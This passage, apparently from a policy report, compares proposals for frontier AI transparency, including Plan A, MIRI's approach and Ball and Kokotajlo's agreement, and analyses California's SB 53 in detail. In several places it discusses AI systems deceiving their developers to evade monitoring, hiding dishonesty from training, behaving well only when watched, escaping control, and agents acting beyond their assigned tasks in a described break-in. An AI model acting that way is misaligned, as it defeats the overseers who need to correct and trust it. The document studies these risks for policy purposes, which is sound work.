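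Under Plan A's "total research transparency", nearly all AI research, including algorithms, code and experiments, would become public at once. Weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres. A cap on how fast data could leave would make it hard to smuggle weights out, and a public log would record everything that left. Both governments would have auditors on site. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which the two countries would then move to licensed sites.

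The group wants transparency mainly because it expects governments to regulate badly. Today, officials who want to know whether a new training method is safe have to ask people at the company that wants to use it. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the company's safety argument. Companies would also have less reason to race for secret algorithms, because competitors would see any advance immediately. The group's second reason is protection against abuse of power, since a company or government would find it hard to train hidden loyalties into a model if outsiders could inspect the process.

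The plan's designers admit that it has drawbacks. They estimate, very roughly, that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with about 14% under the tightest security they considered. Companies might also avoid safety research that could make them look bad, since they could not keep the results private. Incident reporting has this second problem too.

| | SB 53 | MIRI's draft agreement | AI 2040's Plan A |
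|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the information | Hold companies to their commitments and warn the state | Enforce a halt | Steer slower development |
| What outsiders learn | Safety practices, model reports, serious incidents | Where AI chips are and what they are doing | Nearly all research, but not weights |
| Who sees it | The public; incident reports go to the state | Governments and international inspectors | Almost everyone |
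| How they check it | Mainly whistleblowers and lawsuits | Inspections, chip tracking, intelligence | Foreign auditors and public logs |

### Pessimists who call it a distraction

Some pessimists think the push for transparency is misplaced. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that people who are still unworried have failed to learn from what is already public, so new information will not change their minds. The commenter put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major laboratories kept advancing roughly as they had, and thought that watching them closely and applying pressure would barely reduce it.

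The same commenter objected that publishing research would speed it up, and argued that Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had made OpenAI's and Anthropic's success possible. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI knowledge instead, even if the public understood less as a result. The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to harsher measures if the political will appeared.

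The objection about speed applies to Plan A but hardly to SB 53, which covers safety practices and incidents, not algorithms. The claim that no minds will change is harder to dismiss, though it is too strong. It may be true of people who have followed the debate for twenty years, but most legislators have not followed it at all.

MIRI worries that people will mistake weak laws for strong ones. In a 2024 letter to Romney's office, it warned that incentives might push governments towards rules that gave "an illusion of safety". In *Technical Governance Team*, it warns supporters against the reasoning "Something must be done, and this is something, so this must be done." Its governance team has still praised several partial measures as first steps, though in August 2026 it asked whether there was time for a gradual approach at all. A law whose main benefit is a better law later is of little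 use to a pessimist who expects superintelligence within two or three years, but a pessimist who expects it in fifteen has good reason to start with reporting.

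## Where do the two motives agree, and where do they part?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, criticised SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, supported it. Within weeks of the veto they published a joint article in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote that they still disagreed about the bill but had found wide agreement in private about the state of AI.

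Kokotajlo is a pessimist, but Ball is harder to place. Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he takes the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. He belongs among the moderates because he suspects that companies can solve the alignment problem through engineering, but he trusts government less than most moderates do.

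### The four proposals

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also posted the article, which made four proposals. Each could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

1. When a company first sees that a model has reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan, it tells the public. It doesn't have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
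2. The company publishes the document that sets out how its models should behave, which OpenAI calls a model spec.
3. The company publishes its safety cases, meaning its explanations of why its models will pursue the intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It can redact trade secrets, and no regulator has to approve the result.
4. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the final version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

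The list does not include incident reporting. Kokotajlo came close to asking for it in a podcast the two recorded soon afterwards, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. He wanted somebody outside the company to look at certain events, such as the discovery that a model trained to be honest was dishonest in some cases.

### Shared reasons and separate ones

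Both men were unsure how far AI would advance. They wrote that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected something like a new and smarter species. They also argued that democratic debate is impossible if the public doesn't know what companies are building. If only the companies and a few senior officials knew about a world-changing system, they wrote, the imbalance of power would be incompatible with a republic.

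On the podcast, Ball said he doubted that anyone could write good rules for the next few years, because rules often worsen the problem they address. He thought governments could still shape what people know, and that better information would improve the incentives of companies, their employees and policymakers. In the meantime, he preferred that companies largely govern themselves, with private evaluators checking them. He compared this to marine insurance, which merchants and financiers developed over centuries to manage the risk of losing ships.

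Kokotajlo wanted regulation that moved decisions from companies to government and the public. He saw transparency as the first step because it would let society learn as it went and prepare for "more competent weighty regulations". He had also watched colleagues at OpenAI argue about alignment in the cafeteria, and wanted academics to join those arguments before a few people under deadline settled them. When the host proposed mandatory outside inspection, Kokotajlo agreed at once. Ball feared that government inspectors would make models polite and miss the serious risks. Kokotajlo granted that governments had botched many things and said he backed inspection only for lack of a better idea.

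They disagreed about the technical question of whether developers can fix alignment by trial and error. Ball's intuition was that developers can patch problems as they appear, though he said neither he nor Kokotajlo knew. Kokotajlo noted that SpaceX can test Starship by clearing the area and seeing whether it explodes, but presumably takes far more care before putting people on a rocket. He thought trial and error suited models at the level of GPT-4 but not a system about to take over a company's research, where one undetected mistake could be unrecoverable. Ball accepted that companies had a commercial incentive to assume he was right, and wanted them to investigate the question.

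The two motives partly overlap in Ball and Kokotajlo. Ball wanted evidence on a question he had not settled. Kokotajlo wanted better science and better rules as well as a more worried public. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the blog of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, shows the motive of persuasion more plainly. Marsh argued that more expertise in government would "unlock further political will" and also improve the government's strategy. Most of the project's staff tentatively agreed with the post.

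### What each has done since

After leaving the White House, Ball returned to think-tank work. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) counted him among the innovation-minded commentators who welcomed SB 53's whistleblower protections. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which works on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. In *That Untravell'd World*, the Hyperdimensional post announcing the move, he said he had made editorial independence a condition of taking the job. He also said that lawsuits involving OpenAI might be off limits. California has since sued the company over the break-in at Hugging Face.

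Kokotajlo's project went much further than the 2024 article. On the podcast, Ball had said that whistleblower laws should not protect people who publish company secrets, and Kokotajlo had agreed. By 2026 the project called for nearly all algorithms to be public, partly to weaken companies' reasons to race. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of today's models reasoning in readable text. Many researchers think this helps safety, but each company has an incentive to try designs that would end it, in case a rival does so first. Under full openness, a company would know at once whether a rival had done so.

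This argument depends on changing companies' incentives, so it would hold even if nobody changed their mind about the danger. It also supports making company research public, which Ball rejected in 2024, when he worried that it would damage incentives and national security. The two men's minimum demands still overlap, but the regimes they prefer now differ widely.

### An illustrative calculation

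A simple calculation shows how one piece of information can serve both motives. The numbers were invented for this report.

Suppose a moderate thinks there is a 10% chance that current alignment methods are failing badly, and would support binding limits on AI development if that chance rose above 30%. A pessimist has the same 30% threshold but puts the chance at 70%, so already supports limits. Both think a company has a 40% chance of reporting a serious incident in a given year if its methods are failing, and a 10% chance if they are sound.

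In 1,000 cases that fit the moderate's figures, the methods are failing in 100 and sound in 900. Companies file reports in 40 of the failing cases and 90 of the sound ones, so the chance of failure is 40 out of 130, or 31%, after a report and 60 out of 870, or 7%, without one. The same calculation with the pessimist's figures gives 280 out of 310, or 90%, after a report and 420 out of 690, or 61%, without one.

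| | Before | After a report | After a year of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Pessimist | 70% | 90% | 61% |

The report changes only the moderate's position on policy. The pessimist also learns from it, but would back binding limits whatever happened that year, and mainly values it as a way to win the moderate's support.

The moderate's change of mind depends on the exact probabilities, because 31% is barely above the threshold for supporting limits. If failing methods made a report three times likelier instead of four (30% against 10%), the moderate would reach only 25% and still oppose limits. The pessimist could also change position. If the years were independent, five in a row without a report would lower the pessimist's estimate to about 24%. A pessimist who accepted these probabilities and still would not reconsider would be treating the reports only as a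 way to persuade others.

### What silence is worth

The 7% figure depends on companies reporting what they find. If they are allowed not to report and never do, a year without reports is equally likely whether or not the methods work, so the moderate should stay at 10%. If they report one incident in four, chosen at random, a year without reports lowers the moderate's estimate only to 9.3%.

Selective reporting does more damage because it can also make the reports worthless. Suppose incidents arise 10% of the time under sound methods and 40% of the time under failing ones, and companies disclose all of the first kind but only a quarter of the second. Reports then arrive 10% of the time in both cases, and the moderate learns nothing from a report either. A legal duty to report is meant to prevent this, but it works only for incidents that fit the legal definition and that the company looks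 for.

A duty to report cannot help if failing methods seldom produce visible incidents. Suppose a badly aligned model behaves well whenever it might be watched, so that failing methods lead to a report only 5% of the time, while sound methods still lead to one 10% of the time through ordinary bugs. A year without reports should then raise the moderate's estimate that the methods are failing slightly, to about 10.5%. A moderate who still assumes that failing methods lead to a report 40% of the time will instead lower the estimate to 7%.

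Kokotajlo described on the podcast how this could happen. A company finds that its model is sometimes dishonest, penalises the dishonest answers in training and carries on once it detects no more of them. The model may now be honest, or the training may have made it better at hiding its dishonesty. Either way the reported incidents stop, so nobody can tell from the later record which happened. People who agree on a reporting law can therefore disagree about what a year without reported incidents means, and more such years will not resolve the disagreement. That would take other evidence, such as tests that look directly for concealment.

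### Where the designs diverge

What triggers a report affects how much can be learned both from a report and from a year without one. With a trigger limited to actual harm, the chance of a report in a given year might fall to 4% if methods are failing and 1% if they are sound. A report would still raise the moderate's estimate that methods are failing to 31%, but a year without one would leave it at 9.7%, so years could pass with almost nothing learned. With a broad trigger that includes near misses, the chances might rise to 80% and 40%. Each report would then raise the estimate only to 18%, while a year without one would lower it to 4%. On these numbers, someone interested only in persuasion should prefer a narrow trigger and dramatic reports, while a broad trigger is more useful to someone looking for evidence, provided officials can handle the volume.

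The published proposals don't line up this way.

| Proposal | What companies disclose | Who sees it | Are consequences fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | New capabilities, intended behaviour, safety cases | The public, with redactions | No |
| California working group | Safety practices; after release, a short list of harms that can grow | Often the public | No, though it asked for a plan |
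| Winter and Bullock | Safety policies; also test results and security measures | The public sees the policies, a federal agency the rest | Possibly, through if-then rules |
| MIRI, 2024 | Large training runs, security incidents, near misses | Mainly officials | It asks for each company's shutdown criteria |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Nearly all research | Almost everyone | Yes, by agreement between the US and China |

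MIRI is among the most pessimistic groups, yet it asked for reports of near misses, which are less dramatic than actual harms, and expected the government to keep much of the material secret. Those choices suit an organisation that wants officials to be able to stop AI development at short notice better than one that mainly wants to alarm the public. The moderate California group preferred publicity, because outsiders often notice harms first. Whether a proposal favours public or confidential disclosure depends more on who is meant to use the information than on how dangerous its backers think AI is.

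Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue for both public and confidential reporting, with sensitive details kept in the confidential reports. They think confidential reporting belongs with the federal government because states generally lack the capacity to secure or use such material. They also see the burden as small, estimating that the federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

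Confidentiality causes problems for the reviewers too. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run a months-long review of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance all the information they want to publish. Such an evaluator may know enough to be worried but be unable to show anyone else why. In the calculation above, the moderate can update on a report only after seeing it or hearing about it from someone they trust.

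The proposals are vaguest about what should follow a disclosure. Ball and Kokotajlo attached no consequences to the disclosures they proposed. Kokotajlo expected the public to demand better safety cases as models improved. Ball later told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", which leaves little room for deciding the response beforehand. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that would take effect when a specified event occurs. But Bullock, writing alone in July 2026, said he could not promise that everyone would agree on when AI had become advanced enough to make regulation a national security necessity.

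The calculation suggests that both sides would gain by agreeing early on the consequences of a report. The moderate would have to state the 30% line before knowing which way the evidence fell, and the pessimist would know that a report would count. But they would have to argue about the number as soon as they tried to write the line into law. A second moderate, with a line at 50%, could support the same disclosure law and then ignore the report that persuaded the first.

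### An agreement without a shared theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes often reach this kind of pact, agreeing on a result and on narrow reasons for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. He considered this an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show one another respect.

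Sunstein's later essay *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which people can endorse while disagreeing about what they require. Ball and Kokotajlo's shared demand for whistleblower protection is an agreement on a practice. Agreement on "transparency" is closer to agreement on a phrase, since the word covers both MIRI's confidential files and Plan A's public logs.

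Ball and Kokotajlo described their third proposal, the safety case, differently. On the podcast, Ball said a safety case explains why a specific model is consistent with the company's own safety plan. For Kokotajlo, it explains why the bad things other people worry about won't happen. He thought a paragraph saying that the model was too weak to take over anything would do for GPT-4, and he expected the documents to grow to many pages as models improved. If a company exactly followed a plan that never considered that a model might pretend to be aligned, its safety case would fit Ball's description but not Kokotajlo's. The two didn't need to resolve this in 2024, but a court or regulator enforcing the proposal eventually would.

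*Bridging the Gap* (2021) had already applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, as a way for researchers worried about present harms to work with those worried about long-term ones. It accepts that such agreements can be brittle and may only be a stopgap, and that it is hard to predict where they will break down.

Moderates and pessimists are most likely to split over disclosure when evidence arrives, because shared uncertainty was one of the first things Ball and Kokotajlo had in common. In the calculation, a report leads both the moderate and the pessimist to support binding limits, and they then argue about which ones. If no report comes, the moderate, now at 7%, may conclude that disclosure is enough, while the pessimist, at 61%, still wants limits and may come to see the disclosure law as an excuse for not having them. Real moderates have many different thresholds, so a report would also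 split them from one another.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of the two motives. Kokotajlo and Ball both treated it as serious but favoured different remedies. Kokotajlo took it as a sign of worse to come, and his project recommends the slowdown in Plan A. Ball (2026), writing from OpenAI in August, said in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the incident showed agents acting beyond their assigned tasks and building on one another's discoveries in ways nobody had authorised. He accepted that a small category of risks needs collective action, but wanted that action to be "as narrow and modest as possible". These are the views of only two people, and Ball now works for the company responsible for the incident.

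One of their shared reasons, the risk of concentrated power, doesn't depend on whether alignment methods work. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that if developers did solve alignment, whoever commanded the most advanced AIs would have firmer control over them than any dictator has had over an army. Ball's team at OpenAI regards concentration of power as the largest long-run risk from AI. Evidence that alignment methods work would therefore weaken the case for incident reports, but both men would still want companies to publish what they train their models to do. The second of their 2024 proposals, which asks for this, is probably the most durable part of their agreement. The agreement never included incident reporting, which most needs people to agree on what the evidence means.

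## How did the two motives shape California's SB 53?

Ball and Kokotajlo left incident reporting out of their 2024 agreement, but California required it by law a year later. Lawmakers, their staff and the bill's sponsors gave two main reasons for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. They thought disclosure would supply evidence for better policy, which is why moderates want it. They also thought incident reports would let the state respond before a failure became a catastrophe, which is close to MIRI's reason for wanting information. Nobody quoted in the main legislative documents argued that visible failures would build support for stricter rules, although Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project backed the bill.

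### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training such a model, and to be able to shut the whole system down if it proved dangerous. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required independent audits, and made operators of computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

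The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, as Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. Newsom's objection about size was probably not decisive, since he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training computation.

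SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, before it included transparency rules, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor's working group published its final report three weeks later, and on 8 July Wiener added duties based on it. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". The US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

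The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter. It added yearly independent audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents, and a duty to disclose whether a company could shut down its models. Companies would still decide for themselves what counted as safe. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

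By 5 September Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", as the committee put it. The changes were large enough to send the bill back to the committee. The chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. It approved the bill 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it 59–7 the next day, and the Senate voted 29–8 to accept the Assembly's changes on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described its aims as public safety, public trust and continued innovation.

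| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 after July's committee changes | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations costing over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer explains its decision | Allowed |
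| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer discloses whether it can | Not mentioned |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Changes to who is covered | New state board | Attorney General | Legislature, on state technology officials' advice |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

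### Backers and opponents

The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a letter for a coalition of supporters, the Secure AI Project gave the moderates' reason for SB 53, writing that the bill aimed to address the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and to "gather more evidence about" them.

The list of supporters in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) is much broader. It includes the AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory, alongside the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California. These lists don't give reasons, so the AI Futures Project's support shows that some pessimists thought the bill worth having, but not what they hoped it would do. MIRI is not listed as a supporter or an opponent.

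Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position. It told the committee that without the law, companies building more powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. This reason differs from the moderates' and the pessimists' because it would apply even if officials learned nothing new from the disclosures.

Trade associations led the opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that companies could face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

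In a July letter reproduced in Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked Wiener to let companies use their existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside testers' involvement. They objected to letting the Attorney General redefine who was covered. They also wanted to exclude publicly available information and protect companies from penalties for unintentional misstatements. Later changes to the bill granted much of this, but the final law left out their requests for 60 days to fix a violation and for a scope based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

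The committee did not say which objection led to which change, so the resemblance does not prove that this letter caused any particular change. But it is consistent with *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), which says the bill became weaker after industry lobbying.

### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of developers. Every frontier developer, including one that has only started training a model above the 10^26 threshold, must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

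The July version had only one tier, starting at $100 million in revenue. Committee staff took that figure from Anthropic's proposal and said it would spare smaller start-ups. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that revenue is a poor measure of danger, citing DeepSeek, a relatively small Chinese company that built highly capable models. The working group had warned against general company-level thresholds for the same reason. Under the final law, a company with billions in investment but little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety framework.

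### Safety frameworks

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will evade the company's oversight.

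Committee staff justified the framework with the working group's argument that outsiders need to know how developers manage risk. This is the moderates' motive, though Wiener and Anthropic also wanted to hold every company to practices that some already followed. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects a framework must cover.

The July bill required companies to describe their practices "in specific detail". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared this to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras, and the final law requires companies to describe only how they "approach" each subject. Wiener also dropped a requirement that companies explain how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments, which would have helped researchers check them. But the final law is stricter in one respect. Companies must "comply with" their frameworks, a phrase missing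 from the July text, and can be fined if they don't. A company that makes more specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk.

Wiener also dropped the question about shutdown. Bennett explained that it only required disclosure and would not apply to models whose weights the developer had released, because nobody can switch off every copy. MIRI had asked federal officials to collect similar information in 2024, but the California documents don't mention that request or explain why Wiener dropped the question.

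The audits would have tested whether a company had followed its framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance. Bennett argued that the public should not rely on companies to assess themselves. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors, but the final bill left them out entirely. This was the greatest loss for the moderates, who wanted to trust companies' disclosures but verify them.

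### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card.

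The recorded reason is again the need for evidence. Staff repeated the working group's comparison with tobacco companies and wrote that decision-makers needed to understand the real harms models could cause. They also worried that differences in detail between companies' model cards could make some models look safer than others.

The July version would have made it easier to judge how much outside testing was worth. Companies would have had to disclose how long evaluators had the model, whether they were independent and what the company had forbidden them to publish. Companies would also have had to explain why they released the model and what the limits of their assessments were. Under the final law, a company could meet the outside testing requirement by summarising how far evaluators were involved, without revealing that they had the model for only a few days.

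These reports are due only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deployment.

### Internal use and false statements

The law has a separate, confidential channel for models that stay inside the company. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

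Committee staff wrote that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", and quoted the working group's warning that capable systems might deceive the people testing them. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of these risks, which Bennett wrote at the time would help officials, experts and the public prepare. Under the September version, companies would send summaries of the assessments to the state alone. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still thought quarterly reports unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign adversaries might steal them.

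In this form, the duty resembles the confidential federal reporting that MIRI supported, but it gives officials far less information. The company decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary. The law does not require it to report the size of its training runs or its forecasts about future models, both of which MIRI wanted.

The law also bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The final version exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The committee analyses give no separate reason for the ban, although the other disclosures would be of little use without it.

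### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
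- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information already publicly accessible elsewhere and from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Committee staff said the definition applied the working group's advice to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

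Wiener broadened the definition in July by lowering the number of people from 100 to 50. The other main changes narrowed it. The July text counted models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so it covered attacks by criminals who used a model as a helper. Under the final text, an attack that a criminal closely supervised would not qualify as a cyberattack by the model, even if it did $2 billion of damage. The July text also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". A model that stole $20 million in each of 100 separate incidents might have met that test, but would probably not meet the final text's single-incident test.

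### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Companies must report any of four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes about and does harm.
3. A "loss of control" over a frontier model kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

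Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the scale in the law's definition of such a risk, with over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.

The July bill would have required companies to report many more events. These included any theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that damaged only property. Deception would have been reportable without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. Companies would also have had to report the first time a model reached a dangerous capability threshold in their own safety protocols. Ball and Kokotajlo had made a similar proposal in 2024, though they also wanted the public to be told.

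After these changes, if a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would have no duty to tell California under SB 53 until someone died or was injured. A model that escaped its developer's control and did $500 million of damage without hurting anyone would also fall outside the law, unless it had deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. These examples don't settle whether the break-ins of 2026 met the definition.

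The narrower definition suits neither motive well. Committee staff wrote that the reporting system was meant to identify potential harms before they escalated "into catastrophes", but most of the categories now apply only after someone has been hurt. Moderates will see few reports and learn little from a year with none. Pessimists who want early warnings will get them only when a developer detects deception and judges it serious enough to report.

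Companies and officials gain some clarity, because a death is usually easier to establish than a near miss. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had called the July definitions vague and said developers could not report incidents in systems they did not control. But the deception category still requires a company to judge how much an episode has increased the risk of catastrophe.

### Deadlines and confidentiality

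Developers must report ordinary incidents within 15 days of discovery, but they have 24 hours to alert the police or another appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee added the shorter deadline in July after comparing the bill with New York's, which allowed 72 hours for every report. Staff doubted that the Attorney General, who would have received the reports under the draft of SB 53 at the time, could respond quickly to an emergency. They gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped someone make a biological weapon.

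The final law sends the ordinary reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, which already houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The committee's September analysis describes this change but gives no reason for it. Each report gives the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

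Both motives appear in the record of SB 53. The Legislature's findings describe reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. Staff also cited the working group's argument that reports from developers and users would add to the evidence. The Center for AI Safety emphasised early intervention.

The exemption from California's public records law covers both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Legislators reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Officials may share incident reports with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it reviewed. Bennett gave the reason for such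 a report in July, when he warned that decision-makers could overlook significant risks if only the Attorney General saw the incident reports.

Because the law covers so few companies, officials may have to remove much of the detail to keep the reports anonymous. This arrangement can inform officials, but it does little for anyone hoping that specific failures will change public opinion. The public will learn more from the safety frameworks and transparency reports, though companies can redact trade secrets and security details from these if they describe what they removed and why.

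The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, and companies can then comply by following that rule.

### Penalties and annual review

Only the Attorney General can sue for violations of these duties. A court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for this category. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of about $10 million for a first offence involving the cheapest model it covered. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to them.

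The committee called the final penalties much more lenient than those in SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still thought $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". The September changes did not all favour the companies, since Wiener's July version had limited penalties for minor, unknowing violations to $10,000 and given companies 30 days to correct them.

Large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change one, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This lets outsiders see when a company relaxes its own rules, although the state cannot reject the explanation.

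The California Department of Technology must also review the law each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature will decide whether to make the changes. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the law's scope by regulation. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed this as a transfer of legislative power.

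The department's list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. The working group had advised starting with a short list of reportable harms and expanding it as evidence came in. SB 53 has the short list but no procedure for expanding it, so adding near misses would take a new bill, which the Legislature would have to decide on using reports that mostly omit near misses.

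## How do New York, Illinois and the European Union differ from California?

New York and Illinois have since copied SB 53's list of reportable incidents almost word for word. The think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) describes all three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because they are so similar and developers of advanced models operate in all three states.

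The laws still differ in how quickly companies must report, who can see the reports and whether an outsider checks the companies' claims. The European Union's reporting duty is older than the three states' duties and covers more kinds of harm, but lawyers disagree about what it requires.

### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, whatever their revenue.

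Companies would have had to report every "safety incident". The term included any actual disaster, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed on its own. It also included four kinds of smaller event, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" that the risk of such a disaster had increased:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
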